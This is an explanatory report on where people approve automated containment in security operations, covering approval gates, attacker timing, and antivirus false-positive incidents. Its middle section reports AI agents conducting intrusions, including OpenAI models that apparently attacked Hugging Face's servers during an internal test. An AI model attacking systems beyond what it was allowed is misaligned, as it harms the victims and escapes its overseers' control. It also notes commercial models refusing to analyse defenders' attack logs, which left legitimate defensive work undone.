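# Human approval of automated containment in machine-speed cyber defense

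## What is automated containment, and where can a person stand in it?

Automated containment is the use of software to stop an attack on a computer network from spreading. Containment includes cutting a computer off the network, blocking traffic from an address and disabling a user's account. Security staff can take these steps by hand, but software can take them within seconds of the first sign of an intrusion. An organisation that uses such software has to decide which steps the software may take alone and which need a person's approval.

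The decision falls mostly to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Following one alert through the SOC's tools is the easiest way to see what the team is deciding.

### One alert from start to finish

An employee's laptop starts Mimikatz, a program that extracts passwords and other login credentials from a Windows computer. An intruder who controls the laptop may be able to use those credentials to get into other machines. *Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial from the security tooling vendor LimaCharlie, shows how to build a response to this event and gives every setting.

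The laptop runs an endpoint detection and response (EDR) agent, software installed on each computer that records activity, raises alerts and can isolate the machine or stop a program. The agent records that a new program has started and where its file is on the disk. A detection rule compares the end of that file path with three names, including mimikatz.exe, and raises an alert if one matches. LimaCharlie describes the rule as simplified. An intruder can evade it by renaming the file, and it also flags procdump.exe, a Microsoft diagnostic tool that administrators use for ordinary repairs. A production rule would also check the command someone typed or how the program behaves.

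Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software runs response steps across many security tools. It follows playbooks, which are written or programmed sequences of steps, each for one type of alert. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a playbook combines an incident response plan with a business continuity plan, so its writer has to consider how to keep the organisation running as well as how to stop the intruder.

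A playbook for stolen credentials might look up who owns the laptop, where the same account has logged on in the past hour, and whether anyone has scheduled a security test. These lookups change nothing on the network. Splunk's *Building a SOAR playbook for user-initiated approval of automation* recommends running passive steps like these first and then asking a person a yes-or-no question, especially for teams new to automation.

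LimaCharlie's version posts the question in a Slack channel. The message names the laptop and the program and ends with "Isolate this host?" above two buttons, Approve and Deny. If an analyst clicks Approve, the playbook isolates the laptop and records who approved. If the analyst clicks Deny, the playbook tags the laptop for closer monitoring for 24 hours. If no one answers within ten minutes, the system records a denial. It sends at most one question per machine per hour, so that a program that keeps restarting doesn't fill the channel with dozens of them.

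Host isolation cuts a computer off from the network except for its link to the security tool. This blocks a remote intruder's access to the computer, but the SOC can still examine it remotely. The employee using it also loses email, shared files and the web.

### What each action stops, and how staff undo it

Isolation is one of five actions that come up often. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* and Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* cover most of them. The first is part of the manual for Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, and Red Canary is a security company that runs responses through that product.

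| Action | What stops working | How staff undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | All the machine's network traffic except the link to the security tool; a selective setting can spare email and chat | A release button in the console, or a script on the machine itself if the button fails |
| Block an address | Traffic in both directions between protected computers and that address | An undo button beside the logged action |
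| Disable an account | Sign-ins with that account, and the work of any person or program that relies on it | An administrator enables the account again |
| Quarantine a file | Any program that needs the file, on one computer; a ban on the file's hash (a fingerprint of its contents) extends this to every computer | Staff restore the file and lift the ban |
| Install a patch | Often the machine itself during a restart, and afterwards anything that relied on the old behaviour | Staff uninstall the patch or restore an earlier version, where the software allows it |

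Releasing an isolated machine can be harder than the right-hand column suggests. A release button works only if the machine can receive the command, and Microsoft warns that computers behind a web proxy may not recover from isolation, while computers that send all their traffic through a VPN lose contact with the security service. Red Canary's *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation* describes the remedy for Windows: an administrator downloads a script that works only on that machine, transfers it there and runs it locally. Isolation takes seconds, but reversing it this way may take a day if the employee works from home.

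Vendors have responded with narrower actions. Microsoft's software can "contain" a user, which leaves the account active in the company directory but makes protected computers block the kinds of remote connection that attackers use to spread. If the software contained the user automatically, it lifts the containment within five days. It can also block particular ports and directions of traffic on a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a Windows network, and leave the rest running.

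Patching differs from the other four actions, which cut something off that staff can usually reconnect. A patch changes the software to close a flaw before an attacker uses it, and organisations normally authorise such changes to production systems through a process called change approval. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless groups automatic patching with blocking malicious addresses, as routine work for full automation. That grouping looks too hasty, because a mistaken block is far easier to reverse than a patch that has broken a production system.

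### Four places for a person

Each of these actions leaves open where the person stands. LimaCharlie's Slack question is an approval gate, a point in a playbook where the action waits until a person approves it. If nobody answers in time, the software treats the request as rejected. The time limit varies widely between products and settings. It is ten minutes in the tutorial and seven days for the file clean-up actions in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*.

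A veto window gives a person a set time to stop an action that will otherwise run. LimaCharlie suggests something close to this as an extension of its example. If no analyst answers, the playbook sends the question to managers with a shorter timer, then isolates the laptop automatically when that timer runs out. A veto window and an approval gate can show the same message and buttons, but if nobody responds, the gate leaves the laptop connected and the veto window isolates it.

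With review after the fact, a person checks an action that has already run and reverses it if necessary. Microsoft describes an example from QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detection engines flagged malicious activity on one workstation at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and select isolation, started the playbook 14 seconds later, and disconnected the machine from the network at 09:25:28. The analyst who picked up the incident had a log of the steps and could release the machine. A timer would also have released it eventually. This is a vendor's account of a success, and its suggestion that waiting for human approval could have let the attacker steal credentials is a guess. The whole episode lasted 128 seconds, much less than the 600 seconds that LimaCharlie's gate can stay open.

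A person can also set a standing rule that decides in advance what the software may do. Microsoft lets a SOC sort its computers into groups and give each group a level of automation. The software might take every clean-up action automatically in one group but need approval to change operating-system folders in another. Trend Micro offers a similar choice between semi-automation, which creates a task that waits for approval, and full automation, which creates the task and runs it. Sometimes the rule is set by someone outside the organisation. Customers who have joined Defender for Endpoint since 16 August 2020 start on full automation unless they set up their own groups, so some of them use a default that Microsoft chose.

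Most real arrangements mix these positions. In one example from Mohsin and colleagues, a standing rule lets a SOAR platform start the isolation steps as soon as it detects malware, but the rule includes an approval gate, so the platform waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account.

Engineers in other fields drew these distinctions long ago. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's human factors standard, lists ten levels of automation. Levels near the middle include a system that acts upon approval, one that allows limited time for a veto, and one that acts and then informs the user. The top level is a system that acts without human intervention.

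The more familiar terms make fewer distinctions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on autonomous weapons, calls a human "in the loop" when the weapon can use force only on a person's command, "on the loop" when a person oversees the weapon and can override it, and "out of the loop" when it needs no human input. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) defines the terms more loosely for military AI, as direct human involvement, human oversight of an otherwise automated process, and the absence of a human.

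Under the stricter definitions, an approval gate puts a person in the loop, and a veto window puts them on it. Someone who writes a standing rule is out of the loop for each action taken under it, even though all of those actions follow from a human choice. Review after the fact is harder to classify, but it counts as "on the loop" if someone looks soon enough for a reversal to matter. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that a human on the loop of a weapon system is effectively out of it when their supervision is limited enough.

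Security writers use the terms inconsistently. Mohsin and colleagues associate "on the loop" with software that waits for approval, and they apply "human-in-the-loop" to a level at which the software acts while analysts supervise. This is nearly the reverse of the usage in the weapons debate. A product description that promises a human in the loop therefore does not specify whether the laptop stays connected until someone answers. It is better to ask what the software does when nobody replies.

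### False positives, precision and blast radius

The alert on the laptop may be a false positive, which is an alert or action against something legitimate. LimaCharlie gives two ordinary causes: a system administrator using a legitimate tool, or a red team, a group that attacks the organisation with its permission to test it.

Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks. If the Mimikatz rule fires twenty times in a year, and fifteen of those are intruders and five are administrators, its precision is 75 percent, and a policy of immediate isolation would cut off the five administrators. Published precision figures differ widely because they describe different sets of alerts. Mohsin and colleagues cite studies in which up to 99 percent of alerts reaching a SOC are false. Microsoft claims a precision of 99 percent or higher for the detectors that trigger its automatic containment.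 Both figures can be true because Microsoft first runs each of these detectors in audit mode and releases only those that pass. But Microsoft also decides which hits count as correct, and precision doesn't count attacks the detectors miss.

Blast radius is the number of systems and people that a wrong action affects. Wrongly isolating the laptop affects one employee, perhaps for an hour. Suppose an administrator runs the same tool on a server with Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running many virtual machines on one physical computer. The rule fires with the same precision, but isolating that server blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on it. Containing an office's gateway router can disconnect the office.

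These two quantities are easy to run together. Mohsin and colleagues propose a formula for how much autonomy a system should have:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here C is the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the analysts' trust in the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two λ terms are weights. Trust rises with explainability and past performance, and falls with uncertainty. Human involvement is 1 − A. When trust reaches 1, the last bracket becomes zero and autonomy is complete, however large the risk. A detector with an excellent record would then be allowed to isolate the Hyper-V server as freely as the laptop, although a good record makes wrong actions rarer without reducing the damage each one does.

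### Two ways to lose

According to the Australian guidance, automated response can match the speed of attackers who use automation, but a badly configured platform can mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate the systems involved and disrupt the organisation's services. For this reason, the Australian Cyber Security Centre considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team.

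Under the FAA standard, automation should go no further than suggesting an action where uncertainty and risk are greater. This rule gives little help when waiting is also risky. If an intruder started Mimikatz on the laptop, every minute spent waiting for approval gives them time to use the stolen passwords on another machine, after which isolating the laptop no longer contains the attack. But if an administrator started it during an urgent repair, the organisation harms itself by isolating the laptop, because that stops the repair. The analyst in the Slack channel gets the same message in both cases, with the computer's name, the program's name and two buttons.

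## How much time does an attacker leave for a human decision?

An analyst who gets the Slack question about the laptop has to answer before the intruder moves to another machine. Breakout time is the time from an intruder's first access to that first move. CrowdStrike (2026), a company that sells EDR software, reported an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. It describes that average as 65 percent faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes for that year. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

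To contain an attack on the first machine, the SOC has to fit everything it does into the breakout time:

detection + decision + action < breakout time

LimaCharlie's ten-minute approval gate and QNET's 128-second automatic isolation together take about 12 minutes. A SOC that needed all of that time could stop an average intruder only if the alert arrived within 17 minutes of the break-in. The 27-second intruder was too fast for any approval gate and for QNET's automatic isolation, which took almost five times as long.

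With these timings, removing human approval changes the result only if the intruder stays on the first machine for between two and twelve minutes after the alert. The intruder escapes either way if they move sooner, and the SOC stops them either way if they stay longer. An analyst who answers in one minute narrows this range. Software that isolates a machine without first correlating alerts could catch quicker intruders, though probably with more false positives.

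CrowdStrike's average doesn't show how many intrusions fall in that range. Nine intruders who break out in five minutes and a tenth who takes four hours and five minutes would also average 29 minutes. Neither CrowdStrike's press release nor its summary gives a median or the number of intrusions. The average also covers only criminals who reached a second machine, since an intruder whom defenders stop on the first one has no breakout time.

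### Slammer, 2003

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, is the standard example of an attack too fast for people to respond to. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human control. Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructs the worm's growth from network traffic. The best data came from the University of Wisconsin, which logged every packet that reached an unused block of internet addresses. Slammer picked its targets at random, so Moore and colleagues could scale up from the probes that hit this block to the whole internet. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two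 and a half minutes. The worm slowed down because its own traffic overloaded networks, but Moore and colleagues estimate that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The early figures are more reliable than the later ones because the Wisconsin log stopped after two minutes and 40 seconds. The researchers treat their count of 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour as a lower bound.

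Slammer spread quickly because it fitted into one 404-byte packet and needed no reply from the target. An infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for each target to respond, and the number of infected machines doubled every 37 minutes.

Within an hour, people at many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. This cut the flood of traffic but did not limit the spread, because even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), the journal version by the same researchers, states that the worm's speed ruled out any human-based response and concludes that defences against worms must be automatic.

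That conclusion calls for caution because, by their own account, Slammer was unusually easy to block. Its packets were distinctive, and few critical services used the port. Had it spread through the port for ordinary web traffic, they wrote, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. People also had about six months to act before the attack, because Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in 2002.

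### The intrusion of 10 May 2026

Unlike Slammer, which ran a fixed program, a language-model agent runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next step, so it can adapt to a network as a human intruder does. On Sunday 10 May 2026, an intruder broke into a server running marimo, a tool for writing and running Python code in a browser. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) attributes most of what followed to such an agent and gives a timeline to the second. Clark directs threat research at Sysdig, a cloud security company.

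The intruder connected at 18:23:44 UTC and 30 seconds later was searching the server for passwords and keys. The timeline then shows no new step for about an hour. At 19:26:31 the intruder used a stolen key to enter the victim's Amazon cloud account, where it found another key. It used that key to log in to a second server at 19:30:30 and copied an internal database in the next 113 seconds.

Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline adds up to nearly 69 minutes. He also says the attacker first used the stolen credentials in the cloud four minutes after taking them, but the gap in the timeline is 62 minutes. By CrowdStrike's definition, the breakout took about 67 minutes, more than twice the 2025 average.

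The time available to a person therefore depended on which step raised the alert. An alert on the search for passwords would have left more than an hour before the intruder reached the second server. An alert on the first use of the stolen cloud key would have left four minutes before the intruder reached the second server and less than six before the last database query. LimaCharlie's gate can stay open for ten minutes, which is longer than either of those intervals.

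A fast response would have helped only if the SOC chose the right action. Once the intruder had copied the keys, the SOC needed to revoke them, which could also have cut off any legitimate program that used them. Isolating the marimo server would have achieved little, because the keys worked from anywhere. Blocking addresses would have failed because the intruder spread 12 requests over 11 addresses in 22 seconds.

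Sysdig inferred from the recorded commands that an agent was carrying out the attack. The intruder queried a database table though nothing on the server suggested its name, trimmed its output as if for a program to read, and left a note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do." Clark grants that a well-written script could show any one of the formatting signs, but argues that their combination points to an agent. His inference is reasonable, and the timings remain valid even if he is wrong.

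### Hugging Face, July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lasted much longer. The company disclosed it on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agent was responsible. On 21 July the AI company OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

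The AI agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from its first foothold to full control of servers in the company's computing clusters, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a vendor's summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the same reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July. The agent spent roughly two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's systems, according to a passage reproduced in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Counting back from the last action puts the entry around the early hours of Saturday.

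Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system in which language models sort security alerts. Published on a Thursday, it places the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or at most a day before. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that the agent's last action came on that Monday, after the security team had cut the agent's network access.

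A ten-minute wait for approval would have taken up about 3% of those 4 hours and 53 minutes. Most of the delay came before anyone had a decision to make. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

The agent was fast in the sense that it made many attempts in a short time. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed, but the agent could immediately try something else. Each attempt also left more evidence for the defenders to read. Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log and estimates that this took hours instead of the days people would usually have needed. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands, so the team switched to one it could run on its own computers.

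### How long defenders take to notice

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures dwell time, the time from an intruder's entry until the victim learns of it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers its investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median is 122 days for both espionage and North Koreans hired as remote IT workers. CSO Online's *Faster attacks and ‘recovery denial’ ransomware reshape threat landscape* (2026) gives overall medians of nine days when the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 when an outsider reported it.

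Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the investigations. In ransomware cases, where attackers encrypt files and demand payment, victims learned of the attack from the attackers 44 percent of the time. Faster approval would not have helped victims who learned of the attack from the ransom demand.

An analyst can't approve a response to an intrusion nobody has noticed, so a dwell time of 14 days doesn't leave 14 days for a decision. But a long dwell time does weaken the case for skipping approval once somebody notices the intrusion. If a spy has been in the network for four months, ten more minutes will rarely change the outcome, and isolating a machine hastily may warn the spy while other footholds remain. With ransomware, the last few minutes can matter more than the weeks before them because, according to Mandiant, attackers now encrypt the storage underneath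 virtual machines, which locks every server on a host at once.

Mandiant also reports that when criminals who specialise in breaking in pass their access to a second group, the median time from break-in to hand-off is 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This is because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. The second group can then use the malware at any time, so a defender may have much longer than 22 seconds before anyone exploits the access. The pattern appeared in only 9 percent of the 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

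### Attack and response times compared

| Side | What the time covers | Time | Source and year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Slammer doubles its infected machines | 8.5 seconds | Moore and colleagues, 2003 | Packet log from unused addresses, scaled up to the internet |
| Attack | Slammer infects over 90% of vulnerable machines | 10 minutes | Moore and colleagues, 2003 | Estimate from the scanning rate at several monitors |
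| Attack | Break-in to hand-off between criminal groups | 22 seconds (median) | Mandiant, 2026 | Its own investigations in 2025 |
| Attack | Break-in to second machine, fastest | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike, 2026 | One intrusion among those it observed |
| Attack | Break-in to second machine, criminals | 29 minutes (average) | CrowdStrike, 2026 | Intrusions it observed in 2025 |
| Attack | Break-in to second server, marimo case | 67 minutes | Clark, 2026 | Timestamps from one intrusion |
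| Attack | First foothold to control of servers, Hugging Face | 4 hours 53 minutes | Intelliway, 2026 | Summary of the victim's log analysis |
| Defence | First alerts to isolation at QNET, no approval | 128 seconds | Microsoft | Timestamps from one incident |
| Defence | Start of Slammer to blocks at many sites | Within an hour | Moore and colleagues, 2003 | Traffic monitors |
| Defence | First recorded action to last, Hugging Face | 4 days 12 hours | Schneier, 2026 | Quotation from the victim's log analysis |
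| Defence | Break-in to discovery | 14 days (median) | Mandiant, 2026 | Its own investigations in 2025 |

Mandiant's 14 days and CrowdStrike's 29 minutes start and stop at different events, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how far defenders lag behind attackers. The two companies also see different intrusions. Mandiant investigates breaches serious enough to need outside help, so it is unlikely to see an intrusion that a SOC contained within minutes. CrowdStrike reports the intrusions its own analysts observed.

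Most of the firms that publish attack speeds also sell faster responses. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) carries the headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster", and the company's announcement urges security operations centers to contain threats at machine speed. The firms disagree about the cause. CrowdStrike says AI sped up attacks in 2025, while Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) attributes the vast majority of that year's successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

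Averages like these also mix working hours with nights and weekends, when nobody may be available to approve containment. Slammer started on a Saturday, the marimo intrusion took place on a Sunday, and the agent moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend. Three cases can't establish that attackers prefer weekends, and Slammer spread too fast for even a fully staffed team to stop. Staffing matters more for slower attacks. If nobody is watching the Slack channel on a Sunday, LimaCharlie's gate leaves the laptop connected until someone comes back.

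## What has happened when security tools acted against legitimate software?

Wrongly isolating one laptop affects one employee, but antivirus software can repeat a mistake on thousands of computers within hours, because the computers all use the same detection rules and often quarantine matching files without human approval. An organisation that allows automatic quarantine has set a standing rule, and the antivirus vendor changes which files that rule covers with each update.

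Six incidents between 2007 and 2026 show what can happen when security tools mistake legitimate software for a threat. The six exclude the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, because a faulty update crashed those computers without any false positive.

### McAfee, 21 April 2010

McAfee released DAT 5958, an update to its antivirus software's file of malware patterns, at 6 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 21 April 2010, according to a company statement that Krebs on Security (2010) published that afternoon. McAfee meant one pattern to detect the virus W32/Wecorl.a. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the pattern also matched svchost.exe, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Svchost.exe runs background services in Windows, and the computer needs it to use a network.

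Many organisations sent the faulty DAT 5958 file to their own computers with ePolicy Orchestrator, McAfee's program for updating a whole network from one place. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, wrote that this appeared to have spread the file faster. On each affected machine, the antivirus software detected svchost.exe and tried to quarantine or destroy it. Windows then restarted repeatedly or lost its network connection.

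Customers noticed quickly. A thread on McAfee's support forum began at 9:54 a.m., 54 minutes after the release if the forum used Eastern time, and had more than 27,000 views before 2 p.m.

McAfee replaced the file with DAT 5959, but a computer without a network connection couldn't download it. Bruneau noted that ePolicy Orchestrator, which had helped spread the damage, couldn't undo it for the same reason, so someone had to go to each machine. In *McAfee Nukes Windows XP Computers World-Wide*, Jason (2010) described starting the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and copying in a small file that suppressed the faulty pattern. He then moved svchost.exe out of its folder to get past a message that the file was in use.

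McAfee also issued a tool that suppressed the pattern and restored svchost.exe. The company's instructions, reproduced in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), warned customers in capital letters not to restart a computer that had shown the alert until they had repaired it. Review after the fact was still possible, but only for customers who read the warning before restarting.

The scale of the damage is uncertain. McAfee's statement referred to "a number of customers", and the TechRadar article *McAfee's epic fail* mentions hospitals, police forces and the chip maker Intel.

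### Five other errors

Symantec had made a similar mistake three years earlier. At about 1 a.m. Beijing time on 18 May 2007, its servers delivered an update that made Norton antivirus flag two Windows files, netapi32.dll and lsasrv.dll, as the Haxdoor trojan. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reported that the error affected certain Simplified Chinese versions of Windows XP with particular patches. Norton quarantined the files, but iTnews' *Bad Norton update zaps millions of PCs* reported that users saw nothing wrong until they restarted and got a blue error screen.

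Neowin's *Norton Antivirus targets Windows files on Chinese computers* gives counts of affected computers ranging from 7,000 to the "millions" reported by China's state news agency. Virus Bulletin's *Symantec sued for false positive* (2007) puts the number in the tens of thousands and says the incident lasted a few hours. It also reports that a lawyer in Guangdong sued Symantec for about $213 over the effects on his own system. If 10,000 users had each lost that much, the total would have been about $2.1 million.

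In September 2012 the security company Sophos released a rule that matched many programs with an updating function, including its own updater. Sophos fixed the rule quickly, but its antivirus software had already quarantined the program that would have fetched the fix, a customer told The Register (2012). According to iTnews' *Sophos flags own update as malware*, the software quarantined the files unless the customer had set it to move or delete them.

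A SANS Internet Storm Center reader who worked at a medical facility reported that Sophos, which the facility had set to move or delete files, removed updaters from hundreds of its PCs. It also removed a file that the facility's health-records program needed in order to open. The reader called this a threat to patient safety. In *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012), Toronto Metropolitan University told staff on 16 November, about two months after the error, that some computers had still not recovered.

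The error at Webroot, another antivirus vendor, was much shorter. On 24 April 2017, its software began quarantining legitimate Windows files as W32.Trojan.Gen, a generic name for a Windows trojan. Bisson's *Webroot causes massive headaches after falsely flagging Windows files as malicious* gives a two-hour window, while techpartner.news' *Webroot false positive blocks Windows files* says the mistake supposedly lasted 13 minutes. Even so, one user reported losing hundreds of business applications.

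Webroot staff posted instructions in OpenText Cybersecurity Community's *W32.Trojan.Gen false positives* (2017) for restoring the files by hand. A customer replied that the software had deleted some files without quarantining them. Four days after the error, Webroot was still reminding customers about its repair tool, according to a notice copied into MalwareTips' *Webroot antivirus goes bananas, starts trashing Windows system files* (2017).

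From 08:51 UTC on Friday 13 January 2023, a faulty update made a rule in Microsoft's security software match legitimate files, mostly the shortcuts that people click to open programs, according to a company notice on Microsoft Tech Community (2023). The software deleted those files. The rule stops macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows functions directly.

Microsoft released a corrected rule a day later, but TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reports that the deleted files were permanently lost. A Microsoft script could recreate the shortcuts for only 33 popular programs. Woodgate (2023) writes in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that customers who had not switched the rule to block mode lost nothing.

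A Microsoft Defender update on 30 April 2026 flagged two DigiCert root certificates as malware (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). Windows uses root certificates to check who runs a website or published a program, so removing one can make those checks fail. According to Notebookcheck, the two certificates are on virtually every Windows system.

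Microsoft Defender automatically quarantined legitimate DigiCert root certificates, according to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware* (2026), a government security notice from Azerbaijan. In Microsoft Q&A's *cerdigent high severity malware was detected* (2026), a user posted the log from one machine. It shows that a root certificate was removed under the system's own account, followed by "Quarantined successful". Such a log confirms that the software carried out the action but doesn't show that the action was wrong.

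This error was easier to repair than McAfee's because Defender's own updates still worked. A later update restored the certificates, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026).

### One mistake on every machine

These errors are correlated, meaning that when the software is wrong on one machine it is probably wrong on others at the same time. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an organisation has N computers, and on any given day each has a probability p of losing an essential file to a false positive. The expected number of failures per day is Np, whether or not the errors are correlated. The variance, which measures how far the daily number strays from that average, is:

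variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the errors on any two computers. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if all the computers always fail together.

If each of 10,000 computers has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, an average of one fails per day, whether or not the failures are correlated. With independent failures, more than ten computers fail on only about one day in 100 million, whereas with fully correlated failures, all 10,000 fail on the same day about once every 27 years on average, and none fail in between. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the variance in daily failures about 100 times larger than it is with independent failures.

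The disruption varies far more than the average indicates. If a technician needs 15 minutes to repair a computer, one failure a day is a minor chore. Ten thousand failures at once take 2,500 hours to repair, or more than six weeks of full-time work for a team of ten. A hospital employee whose computer fails can borrow another, but not when all the hospital's computers have failed.

Real errors fall between these extremes because computers differ. Symantec's rule did harm only on Chinese-language versions of Windows with particular patches, and Microsoft's 2023 rule only in block mode. Organisations often give their staff identical computers because they are easier to manage, but this makes one faulty rule more likely to affect all of them.

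A rule can affect far more computers than a single quarantine. A security operations center that judges each quarantine separately would see 10,000 small decisions, each affecting one computer, when the important decision was to release the rule.

### Why tests show few false alarms

Independent laboratories measure false alarms by running antivirus products on collections of clean files. *Details of False Alarms* (2026) covers 20 products that the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested in March 2026. Kaspersky had 2 false alarms, Microsoft 3 and Panda 54, and the median was 9.5. AV-Comparatives lowers a product's score if it has more than ten false alarms, and nine products did.

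These counts can't be converted to rates because the document doesn't give the number of clean files tested. AV-TEST, a German laboratory, includes that number in *Intego One*, its results for one product. The test used 1,223,746 clean samples, and the industry average was two false detections, or about one in 600,000.

Products did even better on common business software. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that all 16 products in its March-to-June test, including Microsoft's, had no false alarms on such software. But during those months, Microsoft's Defender removed DigiCert's certificates from customers' computers.

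Both results can be true because, as AV-Comparatives explains, a test at a specific time will seldom catch a false alarm on a file with hundreds of thousands or millions of users. Vendors usually whitelist such files, or notice and fix the mistake very quickly. A laboratory testing on one random day in 2007 would have had roughly a 1 in 365 chance of picking the day of Symantec's error. A test on clean files may also miss a mistake about a certificate, because Windows stores certificates in its registry, a database of settings.

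The counting method also hides the danger because a false alarm on an old program with fewer than a hundred users counts the same as one on svchost.exe. A product that wrongly detected one file in 1,223,746 would get an excellent score even if that file was svchost.exe. AV-Comparatives estimates how many people use each file but doesn't base its ratings only on those estimates. It warns that a rule that wrongly flags rare files can also cause a major incident if the vendor doesn't fix it.

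The March results also suggest that a second antivirus product is a weak check on the first. Fifteen of the 20 products flagged the same clean package, Thinkgrinder. Bitdefender, Total Defense and VIPRE had the same four false alarms. AV-Comparatives says some vendors assume that a file is malware because other vendors detect it, and that this copying is increasing. When several products flag the same file, an analyst may therefore be seeing one mistake that vendors copied from each other.

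### What a person could have approved

A person can approve a detection rule before the vendor ships it, the release of the update to an organisation's computers, or each file removal. The vendor makes the first decision. An organisation can make the other two if its software allows it. The table compares what each kind of approval might have done in the six cases. The answers are judgements because they depend on what people would have done.

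| Error | Vendor test that could have exposed the rule | Would holding the update for a day have helped? | Would approving each removal have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, 2007 | Scan Chinese-language Windows XP with the affected patches | Yes, because the incident lasted a few hours | Yes, if the user refused or didn't answer |
| McAfee, 2010 | Scan Windows XP Service Pack 3 | Probably, because customers reported the error that morning | Yes, if staff refused or didn't answer |
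| Sophos, 2012 | Scan Sophos's own updater | Uncertain, because the rule worked with an online service | Yes, especially where the customer had chosen deletion |
| Webroot, 2017 | Scan standard Windows files | Yes, because the error lasted two hours at most | Yes, if staff refused or didn't answer |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Run the rule in block mode on an ordinary computer | Perhaps, because the correction came a day later | Yes for deleting files, but nobody could approve every macro call |
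| Microsoft, 2026 | Scan the root certificates on an ordinary computer | Uncertain, because users were still discussing alerts on 3 May | Yes, if staff saw through a plausible alert or didn't answer |

Human approval at the vendor would have done the most good, because one refusal there protects every customer. Even careful approval leaves some risk, as another case in the iTnews article shows. In April 2026 Microsoft blocked old versions of a driver that had a serious security flaw, but the block also stopped several backup programs from opening their backups properly. Whoever approves a rule has to check what depends on the file as well as whether the file is dangerous.

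An organisation that holds back updates for a day relies on other customers to install them first and find the errors. If every customer waited, the errors would appear a day later. The delay also leaves computers without the newest detection rules, which matters most when new malware is spreading.

Requiring approval for each removal can help here even if nobody responds, because the file stays in place without it. Microsoft's seven-day approval window for file clean-up would have lasted longer than most or all of these errors, but it could also leave real malware in place for a week.

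An analyst who did answer might well have made the wrong choice. iTnews reported that shortly before the 2026 error, an attacker had stolen codes from DigiCert and used them to obtain 60 code-signing certificates, some of which were used to sign malware. The two root certificates were unrelated to the theft, but an analyst who had heard about it could reasonably have believed the alert. On 3 May, the security researcher Florian Roth was still asking what Microsoft had intended the detection to do.

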